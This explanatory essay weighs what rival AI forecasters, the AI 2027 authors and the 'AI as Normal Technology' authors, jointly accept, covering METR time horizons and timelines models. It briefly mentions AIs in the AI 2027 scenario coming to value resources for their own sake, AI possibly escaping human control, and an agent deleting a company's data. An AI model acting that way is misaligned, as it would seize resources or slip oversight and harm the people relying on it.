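# What disagreeing forecasters all accept about the future of AI, and whether strategy should rest on it

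## What counts as agreement between forecasters

Forecasting artificial intelligence (AI) means estimating what AI systems will be able to do, how quickly people will adopt them, and what good or harm will follow. AI researchers, economists, policy analysts and a few generalists with a record of accurate prediction all make these forecasts, and their answers differ widely. A rapid-progress camp expects that AI will automate AI research within years and that capabilities will then accelerate sharply. A normal-technology camp expects AI to transform society over decades, only as fast as firms and institutions adopt new tools and learn from using them.

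The two camps still accept some of the same claims. A government or research group that cannot tell which camp is right might plan around those claims without trying to resolve the dispute. Whether it should depends partly on the kind of agreement behind each claim, since people can agree with the same statement and expect quite different futures.

### Predetermined elements and critical uncertainties

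Planners at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell faced this problem in the early 1970s. Led by the economist Pierre Wack, they lost faith in single forecasts and began to write scenarios, which were several detailed futures against which managers could test a plan. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) bases the method on the distinction between predetermined elements and critical uncertainties. Predetermined elements are events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. Critical uncertainties are open questions whose answers change which plan is best. Wack illustrates predetermined elements with monsoon rain. After heavy rain on the upper Ganges, anyone who knows the river can say that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days, at Allahabad three or four days later, and at Benares two days after that.

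Shell's planners found something similar in the oil market. The main importing countries were about to need far more foreign oil each year. American oil output had peaked, American gas production levelled off in 1972, and too few nuclear plants were working to fill the gap. The extra oil would have to come mostly from the Gulf. But the planners found no exporting country with both large reserves and ample ability to spend oil revenue usefully. Saudi Arabia, for example, would soon earn more than it could spend well, so it had good reason to leave oil in the ground. By 1973 Wack's team regarded a rapid rise in prices and a squeeze on output as settled. They did not know how high prices would go, how governments and companies would react, or when the disruption would come. Their 1972 scenarios had tentatively placed it in 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation, but it came in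 the autumn of 1973.

The open questions shaped the planning as much as the settled one. Nobody knew when the shock would come, so the planners simulated one before, during and after an economic downturn. They also worked out how much Shell would regret preparing for a disruption that didn't come for another 5 or 15 years.

Wack's article also warns about consensus. It reprints a *Harvard Business Review* poll from the start of the 1970s, in which a panel of business executives expected the decade to bring inflation of nearly 4.5% a year and no recession worse than that of 1960–61. Instead, there was a severe recession and inflation accelerated. Nor was there a consensus about the oil disruption inside Shell, where no more than a third of the critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. People can therefore agree on an outcome that isn't predetermined, or fail to agree on one that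 is. The oil shock was foreseeable because its causes were already at work, and Burt and Wright, in *Pre-determined elements in the business environment*, likewise trace such elements to the structures that underlie a system. A claim that every camp in AI accepts is a candidate for a predetermined element, but someone still has to show what makes it inevitable.

### How to read a forecast

Evidence about what AI forecasters believe comes from four sources. Surveys put the same questions to a large group, as the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) does with published AI researchers. Repeated panels question the same people over time to track how their views change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes one such panel, known as LEAP, which is surveyed roughly every month. In tournaments, participants make forecasts and argue with one another,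 as experts and generalists did over risks to humanity in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Opponents also sometimes write together about what they both accept, as members of the two camps did in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

Most of the numbers in this literature are medians and percentiles. A forecaster's median is the value they think the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. Their 25th percentile is the value they think it has a one-in-four chance of falling below. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI evaluation non-profit METR, published a typical example in January 2026. She predicted the length of software task, in hours of human work, that the best AI would complete half the time by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile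 about 15 and her 80th about 40. She therefore gave a 60% chance to the range from 15 to 40 hours and a 20% chance to anything above it. By early March, after one new model, she expected more than 100 hours.

A single result above a forecaster's 80th percentile does not by itself show that they were wrong, since a well-calibrated forecaster should see one about a fifth of the time. Repeated misses in the same direction do suggest error, and Cotra acknowledges such a pattern with the word "again" in her title.

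Summarizing a group's forecasts adds another step. Murphy and colleagues report that "the median expert" expects generative AI to assist 18% of American work hours in 2030. That figure is the median of the experts' individual medians, the middle half of which run from 9% to 30%. This range shows how much the experts differ from one another and is not a confidence interval for the outcome.

LEAP also polls superforecasters, people who were among the most accurate in past forecasting tournaments. Most of those on the panel qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. Their skill persisted across several years of geopolitical questions. Relying on their forecasts about AI in 2040 assumes that this skill carries over, which is reasonable to test.

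### Five kinds of agreement

With these terms in hand, it is possible to sort the ways in which forecasters agree:

- The same central estimate: people give roughly the same middle value. LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, for example, differ little in their medians.
- A floor: everyone accepts "at least this much". Both camps in the joint statement hold that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet.
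- A conditional: everyone accepts "if X, then Y". Both camps hold that if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI (AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, as well or better, faster and cheaper) within a decade, the results will not look like those of a normal technology.
- An admission of possibility: nobody rules the thing out. Writing in 2025, the signatories said that none of them "would be that surprised" if AI systems at the end of 2029 still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website.
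- Agreement on what to do: both camps want independent auditors to evaluate frontier AI systems regularly.

How much a common central estimate counts as evidence depends on where the individual estimates came from, even though it looks like the firmest of these kinds of agreement. Cotra reached her 24-hour estimate largely by extending METR's trend line. If ten forecasters extend the same line, they will agree closely, but their agreement will be closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

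Forecasters agree on a floor only if the most cautious of them accepts it. The median LEAP expert gives a 75% chance that AI will assist at least 9% of work hours in 2030. That 9% is the median of the experts' 25th percentiles, so about half of them put their own 25th percentile at or below it. A floor that all of them would back with the same confidence must be lower. Forecasters who agree on a floor can also still disagree about how far AI will exceed it. Someone who expects another internet and someone who expects the most important technology in history can both accept that AI will be "at least as big as the internet".

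People can agree on a conditional while disagreeing about how likely its "if" is. Suppose two people both think that Y would follow X with 90% probability, but one gives X a 60% chance and the other 2%. The first then expects Y by that route with probability 54% and the second with 1.8%, a thirtyfold difference. Their agreement is still useful because they can focus their argument on how likely X is. In the joint statement, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who speak for the normal-technology camp, go further and grant that strong AGI within a decade would mean their framework had failed or lost its use.

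Admissions of possibility are weaker still, and readers easily mistake them for predictions. A forecaster who predicts an event thinks it more likely than not, while one who admits it is possible gives it only some minimum probability. If "not surprised" means a probability of at least 10%, then a person at 10% and a person at 90% can both sign, and so can someone who would be equally unsurprised by the opposite. Events can also do little to refute an admission of possibility. If AI systems do book flights reliably in 2029, everyone who merely allowed for failure was still right to allow for it. The joint statement by Asterisk's contributors uses both forms close together. They believe that most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, will saturate within a few years, meaning that AI will match or beat human experts on them. But when they name the benchmarks and a date, 2027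 or 2028, they call this only "possible". The weaker form is still useful to a planner, because it counts against any plan that works only if the event cannot happen.

Forecasters can support the same action for opposite reasons. Both camps support research on alignment, the work of making an AI system's behaviour and goals match what its developers and users intend. Kapoor and Narayanan see it as one helpful safeguard among several. Their opponents consider it extremely important because they expect the other safeguards to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. The two groups could therefore agree on a research budget today and disagree about it later.

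### Shared words and shared measures

Any of the five kinds of agreement can be false if the parties mean different things by the same word. For example, two forecasters might both expect AGI in 2035, but if one means a system that passes any written examination and the other means a system that could run a company unaided, they are predicting different events. The joint statement defines "strong AGI" because differing uses of the term have caused "substantial confusion". Even with that definition, Kapoor and Narayanan treat strong AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, so they think a laboratory could not produce it alone, while their opponents expect it to follow quickly once AI automates AI research.

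Measured quantities leave less room for this. The most influential one in AI forecasting is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the length of each task. An AI agent then attempts every task several times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%.

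The curve, which METR (2026) spells out in a note on its modelling assumptions, can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon works out as h × (1/4)^(1/β). With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, it is only about 1.2 hours. So "a twelve-hour horizon" means one thing at 50% reliability and something about ten times more demanding at 80%.

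The time horizon does not measure how long an AI can work unattended, since agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people. Estimates are also imprecise at the upper end. For Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, METR's estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set that January, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates. Tenfold increases in the horizon also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found the move from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the move from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The growth rate is more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human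 times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way.

Forecasters can accept every point on METR's chart and still disagree about what it implies for ordinary work, including when an AI could do their own jobs. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at 80% success with figures from inside two AI companies, and found the benchmark-based ones 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He had to infer the benchmark horizons from scores on a different index, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the conversion alone is unlikely to explain gaps that large. METR has also widened its tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.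 According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the results show continued exponential gains but weaker performance where the work calls for judgement.

### Splitting the spread of forecasts

When a group's forecasts cover a wide range, the cause may be that its members contradict one another, or that each of them is unsure. The law of total variance separates the two. Imagine picking a forecaster F at random and then drawing an outcome X from that person's own probability distribution. The variance of X, the usual measure of spread, is then

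Var(X) = E[Var(X | F)] + Var(E[X | F])

The first term is the average of the forecasters' individual variances, which measures their own uncertainty. The second is the variance of their means, which measures how much they disagree.

Two forecasters might predict the share of work hours that AI will assist, one with a mean of 10% and the other with a mean of 30%, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. Each forecast has a variance of 5², so the uncertainty term is 25. Each mean is 10 points from their average of 20%, so the disagreement term is 10², or 100. Disagreement therefore makes up 80% of the total variance of 125. If the means stayed the same but each standard deviation were 20 points, the uncertainty term would be 400, and disagreement would make up only 20% of the total of 500. Learning which forecaster to trust would cut the variance from 125 to 25 in the first case, but only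 from 500 to 400 in the second.

Across all the LEAP questions that allow the calculation, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation among experts to individual uncertainty and 51% to disagreement. On the work hours question, disagreement's share rises from 35% for forecasts about 2025 to 47% for 2030, while the overall standard deviation rises from 5.7 points to 22. These shares are approximate because the researchers had only three percentiles from each expert and had to assume a shape for the rest of the distribution, including the tails, to which variance is especially sensitive.

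Neither term measures an error that all the forecasters share. If both forecasters in the example had a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 5 points, the disagreement term would be zero and the total would be only 25, even if the true figure turned out to be 60%.

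## The view that AI will soon automate its own research

The fullest case for rapid progress comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, who has ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents this case as a story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In mid-2025 AI agents still bungle ordinary errands, but coding agents have begun to change how programmers work. By 2027 OpenBrain's AIs have automated coding, and within the year they lead to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at almost every cognitive task. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which people slow it down.

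The writers aimed for predictive accuracy and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, but they did not think every detail was likely. In the scenario, for example, AIs come to value things useful for almost any purpose, such as resources, for their own sake. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving that outcome a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. The causal argument and the numerical forecasts are a better guide than the plot to what the group believes.

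### From coding to research judgement

AI companies improve their models largely by experiment. People pick an idea, write code to test it, run the test on the company's chips, and work out what to try next. The AI Futures Project expects AI to take over the coding first. Programs are often easy to check, and AI does especially well on easily checked work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon on easily checked software tasks is around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. Its author had expected it to be about 4 times as long. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the same post puts the horizon at a half or a third of METR's figure, a much smaller shortfall than Naam inferred from two companies' internal figures.

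Automating the coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but its supply of chips still limits how many it can run. At that point progress depends more on what the group calls research taste, meaning skill at setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. A company with better taste gets more out of each experiment. If AI taste comes to match that of the best human researcher, the company no longer needs human researchers to improve its AI. Each better AI can then help to build the next, which may have better taste still. Progress speeds up from there if taste improves quickly enough to make up for good ideas becoming harder to find.

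The group attaches a milestone to each stage:

- An automated coder can replace a company's whole coding staff. The company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- A superhuman AI researcher can replace the research staff too. The company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
- A top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, matches or beats the leading human experts in almost every kind of intellectual work.

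An automated coder could fall far short of strong AGI, because it only needs to write software. A superhuman AI researcher also needs judgement about AI research, but it might be a poor lawyer or doctor. TED-AI, which the group uses as its own definition of AGI, comes closest. A system passes the practical test for TED-AI if it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The joint statement's definition of strong AGI explicitly requires a system to learn, adapt and coordinate as well as top humans do, and to work faster and more cheaply. The TED-AI test also measures what a system could automate, so a system might pass it before many employers had automated any jobs.

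### How the AI Futures Model produces dates

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced the group's current model, which originally started from METR's time horizons. The model relates them to effective compute, the amount of computing power a developer would need to match a given AI using today's training methods. Each forecaster chooses the time horizon an automated coder would need. The model then extends the trend to calculate how much effective compute that implies and when a company will have it. Repeating the calculation with inputs drawn from the forecaster's ranges gives a spread of dates.

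The model also allows AI to speed up its own development along the way. Extra coding labour helps with diminishing returns, so that 100 times as many coders working in parallel count as only about 10 times as much labour. The model combines this labour with the computing power available for experiments, then multiplies the result by research taste to get total research effort, R. Two equations connect that effort to progress:

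E = C × S

dS/dt = R × S^(1−β)

Here E is effective compute, C is the computing power used for training, and S is the efficiency of the software. The number β measures how much harder software becomes to improve as it gets better.

If computing power and coding labour stopped growing and only taste improved, in proportion to E^m, the growth rate of S would be proportional to S^(m−β). That rate rises over time if m is greater than β and falls if m is smaller. Each doubling of research speed takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before. With Lifland's median inputs in December 2025, 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, each doubling would take about 20% longer than the last, so taste alone would not produce runaway progress. If m were 0.40, each doubling would be about 14% shorter. The doublings got shorter in 38% of Lifland's simulations. Allowing for other influences, including automation of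 hardware research, he gave a 60% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence in under three years and a 30% chance in under one.

Only some of the inputs come from data, and the group describes the rest as "intuitive guesses". One is the time horizon an automated coder needs. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median guess was 3 years of human work at 80% reliability, and Lifland's was about 125 years. If the horizon doubled every five and a half months, that difference alone would separate their dates by about two and a half years.

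The shape of the trend matters even more. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the source of *AI 2027*'s dates, started from a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, because moving from one-month to two-month tasks is probably easier than moving from one-day to two-day tasks. In that case the doubling times sum to 4.5 / (1 − 0.9), or 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years. The group defends this shape by arguing that AI will eventually outperform humans on tasks of every length, which no finite horizon can represent. But the data so far are not enough to tell when the curve will bend. When Kokotajlo replaced the accelerating trend with a steady exponential in the December 2025 model, his forecast for an automated coder moved five years later, to 2034.

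Partly because of this sensitivity, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers. In the simplest version of the second method, the forecaster subtracts one from the speed-up and extrapolates the excess. Kokotajlo thought that AI was making coding 2 times as fast, that the excess was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, giving a date around May 2028. The present speed-up of 2 is Kokotajlo's judgement. He chose it knowing that a METR study had found a speed-up between 1.04 and 1.2, probably an underestimate, while Anthropic's staff had reported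 about 4.

### How the forecasts have moved

The title *AI 2027* suggests more confidence in that year than its writers had. They considered 2027 the single most likely year (the mode), but they gave substantial probability to much later dates, so their medians were later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objects that the *Guardian* and other newspapers compared the old mode with the output of a new model run on median inputs. This exaggerated how much later the group's forecasts had become.

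Comparisons also mislead when forecasts refer to different milestones. The table gives medians from the joint statement, the January clarification, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). Thomas Larsen also co-wrote the scenario.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Larsen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
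| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 | – |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | – | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | – |

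The April 2026 update also brought the TED-AI medians forward by about a year and a half. By November, all its forecasters thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. Given the assumption about slowdowns, if a company missed the forecast date because it chose to slow down, that would not show the forecast was wrong.

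Much of the delay announced in 2025 came from corrections to the model. The *AI 2027* version had neglected diminishing returns to software research and the need for computing power to run experiments. An error in its code had also brought the median for a superhuman coder, a more demanding forerunner of the automated coder, forward by about nine months. With Lifland's inputs, the new model put that milestone three to five years later, and changes in modelling accounted for more of the shift than new evidence did. The April 2026 forecasts moved earlier, mainly because of new results. METR's newer data showed faster growth, and Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, cut the horizon he required from 3 years to 1.

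In November the main cause was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, largely because of AI. The group translated this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group. If METR's estimate is right, the model was badly wrong about a quantity it was built to predict. When the group kept only the simulations that matched the new acceleration, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Its simpler extrapolations mostly fell between July 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these methods rely on information about Anthropic, so their rough agreement is weaker support than the number of methods suggests.

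Forecasts should change when evidence does, so the reversals don't show that the group has no idea. The recent changes are also small compared with the earlier ones. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was around 2070 in 2018 and has stayed between 2027 and 2030, give or take a few months, since late 2020. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021. The medians also leave out wide uncertainty. In December 2025, Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2085. Because of the reversals, a plan tied to one of the published dates could have needed rewriting twice in a year. The reversals provide almost no test of the argument's last step, in which progress compounds after AI has replaced human researchers, because no AI has yet replaced them.

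*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) provides some evidence about the pace before that point. It found that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%, and that most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule. By November the group judged that AI's acceleration of AI progress was five months ahead of the scenario. These findings can both be true because the 65% combines many measures, while the November comparison covers only AI's effect on AI progress, which matters most to the argument.

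The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is outside the group, agrees with the direction of the November update but is less confident. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting to the new evidence, but also that many of the revisions were months overdue, since the companies had already described their internal pace.

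### Why slow adoption may not slow the research

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that even very capable AI will spread slowly, especially where mistakes are costly. They note that hospitals, courts and insurers often still use decades-old statistical methods, and that one hospital tool for predicting sepsis missed two thirds of cases. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. Doctors can consult general-purpose chatbots without waiting for their hospitals to buy a system or train staff. The paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. The study is good evidence that people can bypass institutions, but it does not show how much of their work has changed. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly note that although 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, that use accounted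 for at most 3.5% of work hours. The group answers that hours are a poor measure of importance, because an official might settle a major policy after one chatbot session.

The more important part of the reply is that the argument needs only some organizations to adopt AI. The group names AI companies, governments and armed forces, and the research loop needs only the AI companies. They are lightly regulated, skilled at using their own models and quick to adopt new ones. If the loop runs inside them, slow adoption by hospitals does little to stop it.

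Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that AI must learn many consequential skills from experience in the real world, which takes time. Self-driving cars, their main example, took more than two decades to develop. The group responds that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the delay comes from how inefficiently current AI learns from data, and research could improve that. The comparison shows that learning to drive doesn't inherently take decades, but not how soon AI will learn as efficiently as a teenager or how long regulators would want to test the result.

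The group accepts that barriers are higher in industry, particularly where firms must build robots and refit factories. It expects advanced AI to help overcome them by doing the intellectual work and helping to cut red tape. This assumes the research loop has already produced an AI that can do this, so it will not persuade someone who doubts the loop.

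## The view that AI will change the world at the pace of earlier technologies

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor doubt the loop, but they think most of their case would hold even if the loop occurred. They made that case in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared. The paper draws mainly on how earlier technologies spread.

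Many readers have misunderstood the word "normal", which Kapoor and Narayanan also apply to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to be as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) place their expectations about jobs towards the aggressive end of the range among economists. They reject the view of AI as something like a new species, which will escape human control unless researchers make a technical breakthrough. They see AI as a tool that people can and should control, so their thesis is partly advice. Their forecast describes what they consider the median outcome, without assigning probabilities.

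### From a new model to a changed economy

The two divide the path from a discovery to its effects into four stages, adapting older research on how innovations spread. Invention produces new methods and capabilities. Innovation turns these into products. Adoption follows as people and firms start to use the products, and then comes adaptation, as organizations, professions and laws change to suit them. Narayanan gives an AI example of each stage in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank. Large language models are an invention, and a code editor with AI built in is an innovation. Individuals who use AI to make simple apps are early adopters, and extreme personalization is a possible adaptation.

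Electricity shows how long the last stage can take. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric dynamos were in wide use but had little effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from installing them until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained. Firms in many industries had to learn how to do this by experiment.

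AI companies can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people at once, which removes a delay that slowed electricity and the early internet. But Narayanan and Kapoor warn against mistaking this for diffusion, which depends on how much people use a tool and what they use it for. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and made ChatGPT choose a model automatically. The episode supports the distinction between a model and a product, but it also shows that a company can remove some barriers very quickly.

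Other barriers are outside any company's control. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of failing to modernize it. A better model would not make the institutions involved agree on a replacement. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI often speeds up the wrong part of a process, because earlier software has already made the easy gains and the remaining delays are legal or organizational.

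### Why a capable model may not be a useful one

People who deploy AI cite reliability as their main concern. The original essay uses the term "capability-reliability gap" for the difference between what a system can do and what it does dependably. Standard benchmarks capture only part of this gap. An agent that scores 70% may complete the same 70% of tasks every time, in which case a firm can safely give it those tasks. Or it may have a 30% chance of failing each time it attempts any task. If the failures are independent, it has only a 17% chance of doing one task correctly five times in a row (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17).

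According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors proposed that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine learning conference in July, described how they did it. They grouped 10 to 12 measures under four headings:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.
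- Robustness is whether it copes with small changes in its surroundings.
- Calibration is whether it can tell, looking back, that it succeeded.
- Operational safety is whether people can recover from its failures, which they may not be able to do if it has deleted a company's data.

They applied these measures to models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan concludes that, for now, an agent can have at most two of three properties: being general-purpose, working in high-stakes settings, and running without human supervision. The gap between accuracy and reliability helps explain why firms struggle to automate work with agents that do so well on tests. But two years of results from two benchmarks cannot show that reliability will still lag over the next two decades, and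 Narayanan himself hopes it will improve.

A benchmark may also test the wrong skill. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but the exam rewards recall of legal knowledge, and lawyers are paid largely for judgement. The tasks whose automation would change the profession most, such as preparing a court filing, are the hardest to score because they have no single correct answer. Even a measure of the right outcome can mislead. The sepsis tool that failed in hospitals had looked accurate in its developer's tests. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which in effect gave the model the doctor's diagnosis during testing.

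Software engineering is the hardest case for this argument, because programmers have adopted AI quickly. Narayanan divides the work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering the product, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for the result. He estimates that writing and debugging were about a third of the job before AI. Even instant coding would leave the other two thirds, and he thinks those parts are growing. Forecasters who expect rapid progress can accept this description of today's work and still expect AI to later decide what to build and deliver it.

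AI might acquire the missing skills through practice, but practice is much slower in some fields than in others. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, learned superhuman chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved by learning from their own driving, but they had to do it on real roads, where safety limited how far developers could expand the driving. Much of what firms know is unwritten, and they are often unwilling to share the rest, so AI will have to learn some of it separately in each industry or even each company. New knowledge about people requires experiments on them, and testing a medical treatment can take thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years, however quickly an AI designed it. The argument is strongest in medicine and public policy, and weakest in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

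### Why a laboratory could not build strong AGI alone

Narayanan and Kapoor think the important question about AI is how much power it has, meaning the ability to change its environment. Modern people are far more powerful than their distant ancestors, despite having almost the same biology, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools. So the relevant comparison is between an AI working alone and people working with AI, and better AI can help both.

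This is why they count a system's surroundings as part of strong AGI. To match top humans at their work, a system needs access to records, connections to other software, knowledge that experts have never written down, and legal permission to act, none of which comes with a new model release. Two hospitals could buy the same model and get very different results if only one supplied these things. Narayanan agrees, in one sense, that AGI is already here, since he thinks today's models could transform the economy if people spent a couple of decades removing the obstacles to using them.

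Some definitions of AGI also set a standard that changes over time. They refer to all economically valuable tasks, but once machines do a task cheaply, its value falls and people move to other work. The two therefore doubt that anyone will be able to identify the moment AGI arrived, even in hindsight.

If strong AGI is defined to include its surroundings, no laboratory can build it alone. That definition does not settle how long the surroundings would take to catch up with a sufficiently capable system. The AI Futures Project's test for TED-AI allows three months of preparation by a large technology company, while Narayanan expects adaptation to take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI's power are external to the system "and should be", so the delay they forecast depends partly on governments and firms choosing to keep enforcing those limits.

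The original essay also makes two predictions that people can check without agreeing on a definition. It predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions are narrow. The first would survive an AI beating individual forecasters in an open contest. An AI that persuaded people to give to charity would not refute the second, because people often give willingly.

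### Whether there is a position in between

The guide discourages readers from seeking a compromise between this view and *AI 2027*, as many have done. Each view is a connected account of how technology affects society, so combining parts of both may lead to contradictions. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than by a little. Averaging 2027 and 2057 would produce a date that neither account supports.

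But a forecaster who is unsure which causal account is right can consistently give each a probability, and so end up between the two without blending them. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, which is much later than the AI Futures Project's dates but too soon for decades of gradual adaptation.

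The guide also allows that a reader can accept its economic argument but reject its safety argument. The journalist Derek Thompson did so in 2026, agreeing that AI would affect jobs slowly but fearing its use in cyberattacks and biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, acknowledging that attackers need not wait for organizations to adopt anything. Their optimism about misuse rests instead on the claim that society can strengthen its defences quickly enough. Slow diffusion therefore offers little reassurance about deliberate harm, even if they are right about the economy.

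### What would show the thesis wrong

The thesis is hard to refute in its most general form. The guide reduces it to the "very weak claim" that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, which gives society many chances to shape them. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, just as GPT-5's disappointing reception should not have persuaded anyone of it. But they do treat their prediction that large effects will take decades as testable. They are building an early-warning system to detect when agents reach the capabilities that transformative effects would require, and they say that reaching those thresholds would put much more strain on their argument about external barriers.

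They have had to reconsider self-improving AI more than any other possibility. In the original essay, they allowed that it might speed up the development of AI methods without limit, but considered a gradual increase in automation more likely. They also questioned whether more research would bring proportionate progress, pointing to an analysis of over a billion citations which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. In the September 2025 guide, they wrote that AI was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, and denied that the question was a crux because a better technical design could not remove barriers outside the system. But they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if self-improvement was achieved, which makes the question at least partly a crux for them too.

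By July 2026, Narayanan treated self-improvement as achievable in the laboratory. His keynote presented the normal-technology framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as self-improvement, makes the future unlike the past. He still did not expect self-improvement to put everyone out of work. He argued that self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence are distinct, and that none implies any of the others. Even so, one could make another much more likely, and the rapid-progress camp's argument requires only that.

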